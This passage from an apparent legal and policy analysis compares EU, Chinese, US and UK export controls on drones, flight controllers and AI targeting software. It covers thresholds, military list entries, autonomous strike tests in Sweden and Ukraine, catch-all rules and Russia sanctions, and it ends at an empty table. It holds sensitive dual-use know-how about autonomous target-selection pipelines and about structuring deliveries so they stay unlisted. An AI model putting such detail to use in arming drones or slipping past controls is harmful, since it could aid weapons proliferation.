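For complete aircraft, China uses the same gust speed as the EU but a longer endurance threshold. It lists a drone that can fly out of sight if it can fly for at least three hours, or for at least 30 minutes while coping with gusts of 46.3 km/h. One that flies for 90 minutes but cannot handle such gusts is listed in the EU but not in China. China's threshold for spraying systems is also higher, at 80 litres compared with the EU's 20.

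The Chinese rules are stricter for components. Entry 7A103.b covers autopilots specially designed for drones, with no threshold for accuracy, range or endurance. Most flight controllers made for drones seem to qualify, including the simple one in the quadcopter. Related technology entries cover mission payloads and gimbal stabilisation, which keeps a camera steady while the drone moves.

Other entries apply only to drones that are themselves listed. They cover software specially designed to develop, make or use those drones, and several kinds of know-how:

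- flight control, including the control of swarms
- autonomous navigation, including inertial navigation, matching the landscape to a map, and satellite navigation that resists jamming
- detecting and avoiding obstacles
- the design of complete drones

Radio equipment specially designed for a listed drone is also covered if one ground station can control more than ten aircraft, or if the onboard radio has an effective radiated power of at least 1 watt. The ten-aircraft limit indirectly measures autonomy, since one person cannot fly that many aircraft by hand.

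One Chinese entry measures autonomy directly, but for unmanned platforms on land. Entry 9E904 covers technology for people and machines to share control of such platforms on difficult terrain with poor communications. It applies only if the technology meets all five thresholds:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Compression of images according to their meaning | At least 75% |
| Delay in reconstructing an image | At most 150 milliseconds |
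| Task sequences interpreted correctly on the device | At least 70% |
| Response to natural language | Within 1 second |
| Tasks completed in unknown environments | At least 95% |

This shows that a legislator can write a numerical test for autonomy. It is less clear whether exporters can apply it consistently, because the announcement does not specify the tasks or the environments. A robot may complete 95% of its tasks in an empty car park and far fewer in a ruined building. There is no standard "unknown environment" for measuring success, as there is a standard atmosphere for measuring endurance.

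The Chinese government presents the changes as both a security measure and a simplification. In Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026), a ministry spokesperson cited national security and non-proliferation and promised to approve applications that meet the requirements. *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026), an AFP report in New Vision, gives another aim, preventing "illicit" use in conflicts. Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026) describes tighter control of riskier items and easier procedures for common civilian products.

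Exporters of listed drones that fly for less than three hours can register the details of each shipment, obtain a certificate and export without the usual licence review. But this easier procedure is probably unavailable for shipments to the United States. *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US* (张, 2026) reports that listed drone items bound for that country have faced strict case-by-case review, without any simplified licensing, since August 2026.

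If a drone is not on the list but its figures are close to the thresholds, the exporter must still declare those figures to customs and state that the product is not controlled. Customs can hold the goods while it checks a doubtful declaration. A Chinese quadcopter with the same 43.2 km/h figure would probably need such a declaration.

### American and British rules

Until 2026, the American entry had the same number, endurance thresholds and gust speed as the EU's. In June 2025 an executive order, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", directed the Commerce Department to make civilian drone exports easier. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security took a first step the following January with *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), which let companies export listed drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar countries without a licence. The bureau expected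 this and related changes to reduce licence applications by only about 30 a year. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls eased on civil drones* notes that the State Department took similar action on military drones.

The final rule, in force since 13 August, went much further, dropping the gust test and raising the endurance threshold for national security controls to three hours (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bureau considered that drone abilities once seen as sensitive are now widely available commercially. On this argument, requiring a licence for a common product does little to stop a determined buyer, who can turn to a supplier in another country.

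The American rule still treats some short-endurance drones as sensitive because of what they carry. Steptoe's *Critical updates to certain US export controls for UAVs* lists certain thermal cameras, lasers and navigation equipment with controlled accelerometers or gyroscopes. The bureau was concerned that an adversary could buy a cheap drone and remove an expensive sensor. The EU addresses the same problem with its principal-element test, which requires more judgement.

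Although the new rule mostly relaxes controls, it also lists drones that the old entry did not cover. The law firm WSGR explains that any drone able to fly out of the operator's sight now falls within 9A012, even if its endurance and wind resistance were too low for the old entry. The American entry would therefore not have covered the quadcopter in July 2026, but would have a month later. Its exporter would still need no licence for most countries. It would need one for Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Russia and sanctioned regions of Ukraine, and further limits depend on the buyer and the use.

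The three-hour threshold also applies to software and technology. An American company can export navigation software for a drone with two hours' endurance to most countries without a licence, but software for a drone with four hours' endurance remains under national security controls, regardless of how well it navigates.

The United Kingdom kept the Wassenaar-based entry after it left the EU, so the quadcopter should get the same result there as under EU law. Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026) reproduces an official notice about amendments due to take effect on 1 December 2026. The amendments update the British lists to reflect the international groups' 2025 decisions and add controls on semiconductor equipment, advanced computing and special materials. The notice mentions no change for drones. According to an earlier version, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science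 and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026), an EU general authorisation will continue to cover exports from Northern Ireland, where the EU's dual-use rules still apply.

### The same drone under three lists

The table compares versions of the quadcopter, assuming that each can fly out of sight, has a range below 300 km and is not designed for military use. The British result should match the EU column.

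| Version | EU | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 minutes, gusts of 12 m/s | Unlisted | Unlisted, but figures probably declared to customs | Listed; no licence for most countries |
| 42 minutes, gusts of 13 m/s | Listed | Listed; registration is usually enough | Listed; no licence for most countries |
| 65 minutes, gusts of 12 m/s | Listed | Unlisted | Listed; no licence for most countries |
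| 3 hours, gusts of 12 m/s | Listed | Listed | Listed; licence for all countries except Australia, Canada and the UK |
| 42 minutes, gusts of 12 m/s, with a listed thermal camera | Depends on whether the camera is the principal element | Aircraft unlisted | Listed; licence for all countries except Australia, Canada and the UK |

For complete aircraft, the EU's test is stricter than China's. Any drone that meets China's endurance and gust conditions also meets the EU's, but the 65-minute version is listed only in the EU. A classification made in one country is therefore unreliable in another, even when the entry number is the same. A buyer who is told that a drone is "9A012" still does not know which thresholds the supplier used or whether the next shipment needs a licence.

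One drone can also fall under several countries' rules. If the quadcopter's manufacturer buys its flight controllers in China, the Chinese supplier may need a licence to send them, even though the finished drone is not on the EU's control list. If the drone contains American parts or software, American re-export rules can apply when it leaves the EU, depending on the share and type of American content. The manufacturer therefore needs the origin and classification of each main component, along with the complete aircraft's endurance and gust figures.

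## Classifying tracking and targeting functions

The vision module in Case C is probably outside the dual-use navigation entries, but the manufacturer still has to check its object tracker against the military control lists, which cover weapons and other equipment made for armed forces. Trackers are hard to classify because a filming drone can use the same program to keep a cyclist in the picture as an attack drone uses to stay locked on a vehicle until impact. The two uses differ in how someone chose the object and what the drone does with the object's position.

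### Five steps from image to impact

Software for an attack drone may have to detect an object, classify it, select it as the target, track it and steer the drone into it. Civilian drones already perform some version of every step.

| Step | What civilian drones do | What suggests a military purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting: finding objects in the image | Find insulators, cars or missing people | Training on camouflaged vehicles or trenches |
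| Classifying: naming the kind of object | Tell cars from lorries | Categories such as "tank" or "air defence launcher" |
| Selecting: choosing one object to act on | Follow the cyclist the user taps; photograph the next insulator | Ranking objects by military value |
| Tracking: finding the chosen object in each frame | Follow an athlete | Little in the tracker itself |
| Steering: flying relative to the object | Keep a set distance; land on a marker | A course that ends in a collision; a command that arms or releases a weapon |

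Training data are usually the best evidence of whether a detection or classification function is civilian or military. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that Enabled Intelligence will train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. A power company has no obvious use for such a model. In Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025), the analyst Samuel Bendett explains that the data matter so much to armed forces because the data on board are the only basis for a decision to strike when a drone has no outside link.

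Civilian training data are much weaker evidence of a system's function. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreck of the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. They say they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target (Tu.no, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, 2026). *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that the drone's developers had trained the AI to identify propane tanks. A gas supplier could use the same detector to count its tanks from the air, so a rule that covered only systems trained on images of military equipment would have missed it. The onboard computer was also weak evidence, because it was a commercial Nvidia model that hobbyists can buy.

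Automatic selection is not military in itself either, since the insulator inspection system described earlier picks its next subject without input from the pilot. The selection rule is a better indication of military purpose, because a civilian operator rarely needs software that ranks a radar vehicle above a lorry.

Tracking is the step that reveals least about whether a drone is meant for military use. Parrot's *Vizgard powering ANAFI UKR with AI* describes Vizgard software that followed more than 50 people and vehicles at once in daylight and thermal video. Vizgard showed it to NATO commanders, but a firm that manages festival crowds could want the same function. The drone in the demonstration could also dodge interceptors by itself, which points more clearly to military use.

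Steering a drone onto a collision course is strong but not conclusive evidence of a military purpose. A civilian drone landing on a marker also closes in on it, though it slows down, and a police drone may deliberately ram an intruding drone over an airport. A release mechanism alone is weak evidence, because delivery drones use one to drop parcels. An interface that arms an explosive has very few civilian uses, one of which is avalanche control.

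### What the EU's military list covers

The EU's shared list is the Council of the European Union's *Common Military List of the European Union* (2025), which the Council updated on 23 February 2026. Member states apply it through national law and decide on licences themselves. Unlike most dual-use items, military items also need a licence to move between member states. The product list for those transfers must strictly correspond to the Common Military List, according to the European Commission directive that updates it. A German manufacturer that sells a listed tracker to the French army therefore needs a transfer licence, although a general one often covers sales to another member state's armed forces.

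Five entries matter most for an autonomy stack. Their wording follows the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list and has changed little, but an exporter should check it against the February 2026 text.

| Entry | Operative words | What it can cover in a drone |
|---|---|---|
| ML5 | "target acquisition, designation, range-finding, surveillance or tracking systems", if "specially designed for military use" | A vision module built to find or follow military targets |
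| ML10 | Unmanned aircraft "specially designed or modified for military use", and their specially designed components | An attack drone; a guidance module made for it |
| ML11 | Electronic equipment "specially designed for military use" | Guidance and navigation equipment that no other entry covers |
| ML21.a | Software "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce, operate or maintain listed equipment | A program that runs a listed drone or tracking system |
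| ML21.c | Software that enables unlisted equipment to "perform the military functions" of listed equipment | A program that turns a civilian drone into a weapon |

None of these entries has a threshold for range, accuracy or degree of autonomy, so a poor tracker designed for war can be on the list while an excellent one designed for filming sports is not. ML5 covers equipment "specially designed" for military use, whereas ML10 and ML21 add "or modified". A company that adapts a civilian tracking module for an army can therefore argue that the hardware remains outside ML5, but the adapted software may still fall under ML21.

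ML21.c is the entry most relevant to the war in Ukraine. A racing quadcopter with an ordinary camera and flight controller is not military equipment. If a company writes software that enables the quadcopter to find and target vehicles, ML21.c can cover that software even though none of the quadcopter's physical parts are on the military list. The exporter therefore cannot rely on the customer's airframe being civilian.

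Trained models fit awkwardly into these categories. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), which uses much of the same Wassenaar wording, defines a program as a sequence of instructions. A file of neural network weights contains numbers and does nothing until a program runs it. Together with that program, it should count as software. On its own, it might count as technology, which the list defines as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The definition's examples include models, algorithms and tables.

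Technology has its own entry, ML22, which uses the same "required" test as the dual-use list. Labelled combat footage could meet that test because it gives a detector its military function, though a general method for training detectors should not. An exporter therefore has to classify the footage and the weights as well as the finished program.

### Functions on the US Munitions List

American law regulates military exports through eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*. Like the EU's list, it covers military drones, but some of its entries describe a function without separately requiring a military purpose.

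Category VIII(h)(12) covers flight control and vehicle management systems for drones with swarming capability. It describes these as drones that "interact with each other to avoid collisions and stay together", or that coordinate targeting if they carry weapons. Read literally, this could include civilian inspection drones flying in formation around a pylon. A light show in which every drone follows its own stored path should fall outside the category, because the drones do not respond to one another.

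A military example is easier to classify. In January 2026, Auterion (2026) announced that one operator had commanded three armed drones against three targets at a range in Florida. The Defense Post's *Auterion Tests One-to-Many Strike With Combat Drone Swarm* reports that the operator assigned the objectives and the software handled navigation, formation, terminal guidance and collision avoidance between the drones. Formation control and collision avoidance alone would match the entry's description, even if the drones were unarmed.

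Category VIII(h)(8) covers "threat-adaptive autonomous flight control systems", which the State Department clarified in 2016 in *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*. The term means a system that changes the flight path without the pilot's input to reduce the danger from hostile threats. A system that only avoids obstacles such as trees doesn't qualify, but an American version of Vizgard's interceptor evasion might.

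Category XII(a) covers fire control, the equipment and software that aim a weapon or direct its fire, along with equipment for guiding munitions. An object tracker that only supplies a picture to a camera operator does not aim a weapon, but a system that uses the tracker's output to direct an armed drone towards a vehicle comes much closer to being covered. Category I(c) similarly covers firearms specially designed to integrate fire control, automatic tracking or automatic firing. Under a note to that entry, merely attaching a device to the firearm does not count as integration.

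These entries change more often than the EU's. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) added some items, removed others and collected the definitions in one section. The government amended the wider body of rules again in July 2026. An exporter should therefore check the wording on the day of shipment. The entries also affect European manufacturers, because a drone that contains an American munitions item generally needs American permission for re-export, however small the item's share of the drone's value.

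### "Specially designed or modified for military use"

The EU list does not define this phrase either, but it is usually taken to refer to the item's design rather than its buyer. The inspection drone in Case B does not become military equipment when a defence ministry orders it, and a military tracker stays on the list even if a film company buys it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted similar wording in *InsTiimi* (2012), a case about a turntable with possible civilian uses that the Finnish armed forces bought for electromagnetic measurements without the usual tender. The Court held that a state could skip the tender for such a product only if the product's intrinsic characteristics showed that it was specially designed or developed for military purposes, including through substantial modification. The case concerns procurement, so it applies to export control only by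 analogy, but it supports examining a product's characteristics before considering who is buying it.

Legislators can also choose a stricter test. The British list covers smoke projectors "specially designed or modified for military use", but its entry for optical weapon sights on firearms covers any sight with electronic image processing, so the exporter does not need to know the designer's intent.

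The American definition of "specially designed" depends more on records. A part or program that engineers developed for both military and civilian products can fall outside the definition, but the exporter needs documents from the time of development to prove this. An explanation written after an army places an order is not enough. European manufacturers would benefit from keeping similar records, even though the EU list does not require them.

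An airframe usually shows its modifications. An inspector can see a reinforced mount, a bomb rack or a larger propeller, and can compare the aircraft with the civilian model. Software is harder to judge for several reasons:

- A small change can have a large effect. Replacing a following distance of ten metres with zero may take one line, while a new camera driver may take thousands of lines and have no military significance.
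- The military function may be present but switched off. If the manufacturer ships one program to everyone and unlocks target ranking with a key, the civilian customer also receives the modified software.
- Many improvements serve both markets. Better tracking through smoke helps firefighters as well as soldiers.
- The product can change after export. A company may deliver an ordinary detector in March and send new weights in June.

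Shared development makes the third problem worse. Suppose an army pays a manufacturer to make its tracker recover faster after losing an object, and the manufacturer adds the improvement to its civilian product. The civilian version probably stays unlisted, provided the manufacturer can show the civilian need, even though the army's payment suggests a modification for military use. Inspectors lose sight of insulators too, and the improved tracker has no feature that only an army would want. If the army instead paid for a function that ranks armoured vehicles, leaving that function in the civilian version could put the whole program on the list.

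A manufacturer can classify each release. It should record what changed, who asked for the change, which civilian customers need it and whether a user can switch it on later. Where possible, it should keep target categories, steering modes and weapon interfaces in separate packages. This makes it easier to argue that the rest of the program remains unmodified, although it does not make a military package civilian.

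### Case C with a model of armoured vehicles

The table shows the likely result for Case C under the EU list if the manufacturer does any extra work for the Ukrainian buyer before delivery.

| Version of the module | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Tracker trained for inspection; no changes for the buyer | Outside the military list |
| The same tracker, with software written to connect it to the buyer's attack drone | The connecting software probably falls under ML21.a |
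| Detector trained on armoured vehicles, which marks them on the pilot's screen | Software probably under ML21; the module possibly under ML5 |
| The same detector, with software that steers the drone to impact | Software almost certainly under ML21; the module probably under ML5, ML10 or ML11 |

The unmodified module stays off the list because its engineers designed it to follow insulators, and the buyer's plans do not change that. Those plans may still create a licence requirement under a catch-all control.

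A supplier may overlook the connecting software because it regards adapting its module to a new drone as customer support. Software that the supplier writes specially to operate an attack drone under ML10 can fall under ML21.a, even if it only translates messages between the module and the flight controller. A supplier that wants to keep its delivery unlisted could publish a general interface for all customers and leave the adaptation to the buyer.

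For the armoured-vehicle model, the manufacturer would have to explain what civilian need the training served. It might say that organisations mapping wrecked tanks for clearance need the model. That explanation is plausible if the training images show burnt-out wrecks and such organisations asked for the product. It is weak if the images show moving columns filmed from an attack drone and the only order comes from a drone maker that supplies an army. The buyer's specifications are evidence of what the engineers set out to make, although the buyer's identity does not decide the classification.

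The manufacturer could also ship the module first and send the model later as a download. The download would need its own classification and probably a licence. If the parties had agreed on both deliveries from the start, an authority could reasonably treat them as one military product.

### The Swedish test: who selected the target?

A test in Sweden shows how software can take over the selecting step from a person. In January 2026, a small drone over a range found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. The drone was an ALMA from the arms maker BAE Systems, with onboard AI from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. ALMA stands for "Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition", and BAE's Bofors business presented it as a concept that month, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale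 up*.

The strike received little attention until September, when Amir (2026) reported it for TechRadar in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The article noted that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. InternetUA adds that people defined the mission and its limits, pressed a button to start it and kept a pilot on standby with a continuous connection. The pilot never intervened. BAE's press release about the three-day event did not mention the strike.

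Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (February 2026) describes what seems to be the same demonstration, though it names a different airframe and different types of target vehicle. In Scaleout's account, the software detected objects, estimated their positions, ranked them, chose one and pursued it, and could find it again after losing sight of it. The ranking criteria can change from mission to mission.

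In the Swedish test, people therefore still decided where the drone could attack and what made one object more valuable than another. They did not choose the individual vehicle, whereas a pilot using the guidance modules common in Ukraine does. They made their decisions before the drone had found anything, so those decisions could not account for a bystander near the vehicle or a crew trying to surrender. The standby pilot could have responded to either, but only because the connection stayed up. An army would most need the drone to act alone under jamming, when the pilot could no longer intervene.

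The test conditions were also favourable. The organisers knew which vehicles were on the range, and the drone did not have to distinguish a military lorry from a civilian one. The test shows that a small aircraft can carry out all five steps, but it provides little evidence of how often the software would choose the wrong object in a town.

For export classification, the finished attack system is clearly military, but not all of its parts are. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) says that Scaleout develops its machine learning technology for the car industry and smart factories as well as defence. A platform that sends updated models to devices could serve all three without modification, unlike Scaleout's software for ranking military vehicles. The reconnaissance function falls between the two. According to Scaleout, it can run without starting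 an approach, so a customer could buy it without the attack function.

### A definition based on function

Some researchers want to regulate such weapons by what their software does. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose extra oversight for military systems that meet two conditions:

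- Machine learning is necessary for the system to function and brings risks specific to AI, such as misidentifying targets or performing badly in unfamiliar surroundings.
- At least one capability that needs machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person supervises it.

The proposal responds to definitions that are either too wide or too narrow. The United States has described autonomous weapons to the UN as systems that can identify, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Critics object that this definition could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Definitions that require "full autonomy" are too narrow because they leave out most weapons now in use. A weapon can also switch between modes, with a person approving the strike on one mission and software deciding on the next.

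The next table applies the two conditions to systems like those already discussed.

| System | Machine learning necessary? | Contributes to lethal force? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1980s that attacks radars | No | Yes | No |
| Module that locks on to a patch of pixels by fixed rules | No | Yes | No |
| Module that recognises the target with a neural network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
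| Program that recommends targets to a commander | Yes | Yes, by advice | Yes |
| Learned navigation in an attack drone | Yes | Only indirectly | Probably not |
| Tracker in a power-line inspection drone | Yes | No | No |

The definition works well for the Swedish test. It still covers the system even though people set the zone and a pilot was on standby, because neither of its conditions depends on whether humans supervise the system. It also covers advisory software, which can influence a decision to kill without controlling a drone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues include such software partly because people under time pressure often defer to a machine's recommendation.

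They leave Harpy out deliberately, arguing that its simple tracking is predictable and that earlier rules already cover such weapons. That argument is less convincing for the pixel-locking module, which is less reliable than the neural network. The pilot loses control at the same point in the flight with either module, yet only the neural network would trigger the extra oversight. A manufacturer could also dispute whether machine learning is "necessary" if the drone has a simpler tracker as a fallback.

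The definition is also limited for an exporter because it describes a complete weapon, or at least software already assigned to one. The vision module in Case C contributes nothing to lethal force until someone installs it in an attack drone, so the definition would cover the Ukrainian weapon but not the European sale. It could help an army decide what to test before use, but it could not replace the military lists, which have to classify parts before anyone knows exactly how they will be used.

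### When one general model does several steps

Component lists work best when each step has its own software, because an inspector can then examine the detector's categories, the selection rule and the steering mode separately. General-purpose AI models, which can interpret images and instructions across many tasks, could instead combine detecting, selecting and planning in one file.

Some products already accept orders in ordinary language. BAE Systems' *How AI can help frontline drone operators* describes language models that turn spoken or typed orders into commands, while separate models recognise objects. In that design, an exporter can still inspect the recognition model for military categories. If one general model did both jobs, the category might appear only in the operator's instruction during the mission. A power company looking for cracked insulators and an army looking for artillery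 could then use the same model with identical weights.

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that general-purpose systems still lack the capability and speed to match human drone operators. Small, narrow models react quickly but cannot handle many of the complex decisions on a battlefield. Large models can make such decisions, but they are too slow for many flying tasks and have not been shown to work reliably in changing conditions. They also need chips that are too heavy, expensive and power-hungry for most small drones.

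GovAI forecasts that models as capable as the best ones at the time of its analysis will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. The forecast assumes that hardware limits stay the same and models keep becoming more efficient at the current rate. A drone that can carry a capable model may still fly too slowly or make bad choices, so the forecast does not predict when autonomous attacks will become reliable.

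Until then, GovAI expects the most sophisticated autonomy to run on computers outside the drone or on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft, while cheap mass-produced drones carry more limited software. Separate detectors and trackers will therefore probably remain the norm for a while in the modules that European suppliers are most likely to sell to Ukraine, and the existing lists can still be applied to those components step by step.

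If a general model does run on the drone, the model itself would be hard to classify under the EU list. Its developers trained it for many purposes, so it is not specially designed for military use, and a buyer who only gives it instructions has not modified it. The list could still cover three other things: a version of the model fine-tuned on combat footage, which is a modified file; the software that turns the model's answers into flight commands, which may contain an attack mode; and the drone itself, which may have a warhead or a release mechanism.

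Fine-tuning is likely to be common, because the ordinary training of general models includes little military data. Leading American developers keep their weights private and restrict military use, which according to GovAI prevents drone makers from fine-tuning their models. Drone makers can instead use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and the best of these come from China. An exporter that fine-tunes such a model to recognise armoured vehicles must classify a military modification, much as in Case C. If the customer downloads the original model and fine-tunes it itself, the exporter supplies only an unmodified module and has no model to list.

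GovAI recommends that American AI companies consider giving vetted defence firms less restricted access to coding tools so that those firms can build military autonomy software. Such access would leave a record of who received it and for what purpose, which could help an authority judge whether a company developed a program for military use, even when the code closely resembles civilian code.

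## Checking the buyer and the end use of unlisted parts

The unmodified vision module in Case C is probably on neither the dual-use list nor the military list. The manufacturer still has to find out who will use it and for what, because catch-all controls can apply to unlisted items and sanctions impose further obligations where goods could end up in Russia.

### What triggers the EU catch-all

In Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation, the European Union (2021) limited the catch-all to three end uses:

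- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and missiles that can deliver them
- a military end use, if the purchasing country or the country of destination is under an arms embargo
- parts for military items that someone exported from an EU country without the necessary authorisation

"Military end use" covers building an item into something on a member state's military list, as when a factory fits a vision module into an attack drone. It also covers equipment and unfinished products for making such items. An army that buys a complete inspection drone and flies it for reconnaissance has not built it into anything, so under the wording of Article 4 the catch-all may not apply to that sale, even if the army's country is under an embargo.

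The exporter's duties depend on how it learns of the end use. If the national licensing authority informs the exporter that the items "are or may be intended" for one of the three uses, the exporter needs a licence, whatever it thinks of the buyer. If the exporter is itself aware that the items are intended for such a use, it must notify the authority and should hold the shipment until the authority decides whether to require a licence.

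The regulation does not define "aware", but its structure suggests that the word means actual knowledge. The rule on awareness leaves out the words "or may be", and Article 4(3) lets member states add a weaker trigger, "grounds for suspecting". That option would be pointless if suspicion already counted as awareness. A company would still struggle to deny knowing what its own order says, such as a specification that names an attack drone.

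Article 4 also does not expressly require exporters to investigate. It lacks the reference to the exporter's "due diligence findings" that appears in the parallel rule on surveillance technology. A company that asks fewer questions may therefore learn less and so have fewer duties under Article 4. The sanctions rules partly correct this weakness.

### Which destinations count

An arms embargo counts if it rests on a decision or common position of the Council of the EU, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. Russia and Belarus are under EU embargoes, but Ukraine is not. China's status is less clear, because the EU's embargo on it dates from a 1989 political declaration by the European Council, which is not one of the acts the definition lists. An exporter with a Chinese customer should ask its authority whether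 that embargo counts.

The manufacturer in Case C therefore needs no licence under Article 4 for a module it knows will guide attack drones, provided the drones are for Ukraine. The table applies the rule to this sale and some variations.

| Situation | Result under Article 4 |
|---|---|
| A Ukrainian company fits the module to attack drones for Ukraine's army | No licence needed |
| The authority informs the manufacturer that a reseller's order may be for weapons in an embargoed country | Licence needed |
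| The manufacturer knows this about the reseller without being told | It must notify the authority, which decides |
| The manufacturer only suspects it | Depends on the member state |
| The army of an embargoed country wants a complete inspection drone for reconnaissance | Possibly outside the catch-all; the manufacturer should ask the authority |

If the embargoed country is Russia, sanctions prohibit most of these sales anyway.

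### What member states add

According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 15 member states, including Italy, Sweden, Denmark and the Czech Republic, require a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspecting one of the three end uses. In Belgium, Flanders and Wallonia do too. Eleven countries, including Germany, France, Poland and the Netherlands, have not added this requirement. A Swedish company with an unexplained order from a reseller may therefore need a licence where a German one does not, although the German authority can still require one by notifying the company. Companies cannot avoid the stricter rule by shipping from another country, because the country where the exporter is established issues the licence.

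Under Article 9, a member state can also control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, and 19 of the 27 do so. Some of these controls depend on the destination. Germany's national list, for example, includes base stations for a type of professional radio network, but only for Sudan and South Sudan.

Article 10 lets one country use another's list. Suppose Germany added visual navigation modules to its national list and the Commission published the entry. A Dutch exporter would then need a licence for such a module only if the Dutch authority informed it that the module might be for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

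Technical assistance can also require a licence. The regulation covers assistance with listed items, but Ireland, Croatia, Italy, Hungary, Sweden and Flanders extend the licence requirement to unlisted items if the authority has informed the provider of a prohibited end use. An engineer who tunes a customer's drone by video call is providing technical assistance.

### Sanctions on Russia and the ban on re-export

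The EU has banned exports of listed dual-use items to Russia's military since 2014. In 2022 it extended the ban to civilian buyers, with very limited exceptions, and it has since also banned many unlisted goods. These bans apply whether or not the exporter knows of a military purpose, although that knowledge is very important under Article 4.

Ordinary electronics get special attention if they are on the list of common high priority items, which covers goods that investigators often find in Russian weapons in Ukraine or that Russia needs to develop and make its weapons. Squire Patton Boggs describes the list as fifty customs codes that span microelectronics, wireless components, connectors, bearings, optics and printed circuits, along with machinery for making and testing chips. A customs code identifies a kind of product, so the same code can cover a processor for a drone and one for a washing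 machine. An exporter therefore cannot avoid the rule by showing that its processor is slow or that its engineers designed it for civilians.

Article 12g of the sanctions regulation requires exporters of these items, firearms, and goods related to aviation and jet fuel to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, contracts concluded since 19 December 2023 have had to contain the clause from 20 March 2024. The European Commission (2024) says the clause must come with adequate remedies, which could include a contractual penalty and the right to cancel further deliveries. The Commission tells exporters not to sell to a buyer outside the EU that refuses the clause.

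The duty does not apply to sales to certain partner countries, such as the United States and Japan, but Ukraine is not one of them. The priority list includes codes for processors and for parts of unmanned aircraft, so the manufacturer in Case C probably has to put the clause in its contract, even though its customer is at war with Russia. Exporters of priority items must also assess the risk that their goods will reach Russia, record the assessment and set up procedures to reduce the risk, whereas Article 4 imposes no such duty to investigate.

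The clause binds only the customer that signs it. If that customer sells the module to a local dealer and the dealer resells it, the manufacturer has a claim against the customer but not against the dealer. The manufacturer can stop doing business with the customer, but it can't get the module back.

### The American catch-all

American rules define knowledge more broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer it if an exporter deliberately avoided the facts, so a company that chooses not to ask is in a worse position than under the wording of Article 4. The Commerce Department can also tell a company that it needs a licence, and its Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive American goods, in many cases even ordinary ones, without a licence.

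Separate controls on military end uses apply to a short list of countries, including Russia, Belarus and China. For Russia, the rules cover many everyday electronics, listed by customs code, and some products that foreign factories make with American technology. A European module built around an American computer can fall under both systems.

### Western parts in Russian drones

Parts recovered from weapon wreckage provide evidence on how well these rules work. Bondar's April 2026 CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, used a public database in which Ukrainian military intelligence records the foreign components it finds in Russian weapons. The database held more than 5,350 components in January 2026. Bondar selected those from unmanned aircraft that could support AI on board, which left 705: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors.

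Companies headquartered in the United States made about 69% of the memory units, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors. Weighted by the number of parts in each group, the US share is about 56% of the whole sample. Swiss companies made over a fifth of the processors. Chinese companies made about 16% of the sensors but less than 9% of all the parts.

The figures are based on where the maker is headquartered, so they don't show where a part was made, who sold it or which country Russia bought it from. Bondar concludes that Western chips reach Russia mainly through China. Direct exports from Western countries fell sharply after 2022, while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose, often with help from intermediaries elsewhere. China can therefore be the largest supplier even if its companies made only a small share of the parts in this sample.

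The sample has other limits:

- **Selection.** It contains parts from drones that Ukraine recovered and examined. A drone that burnt out or fell on Russian-held ground is missing, and investigators may look more closely at new models than at familiar ones.
- **Counting.** It counts components, not drones. One well-documented aircraft with many chips can weigh more than several simpler ones.
- **Function.** Bondar included every processor theoretically capable of running AI. The sensors include accelerometers and gyroscopes, which any drone needs to stay level. The presence of a part does not mean that the drone flew or chose targets by itself.
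- **Timing.** Russia could have bought some parts before the bans, although this cannot explain all of them. Ukrainian intelligence found a computer made in March 2025 in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M, as DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports.

The study is good evidence that Russia still obtains Western commercial electronics for its drones despite the controls. It cannot show how much the controls have achieved, because nobody knows how many parts Russia would have bought without them, or at what price. A count of recovered chips also would not reveal higher costs, delays or unreliable supplies.

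### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone crashed into a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. It was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia produces in large numbers. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and that it then selected its exact target itself. This account comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

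Some parts of the account rest on firmer evidence than others.

| Statement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
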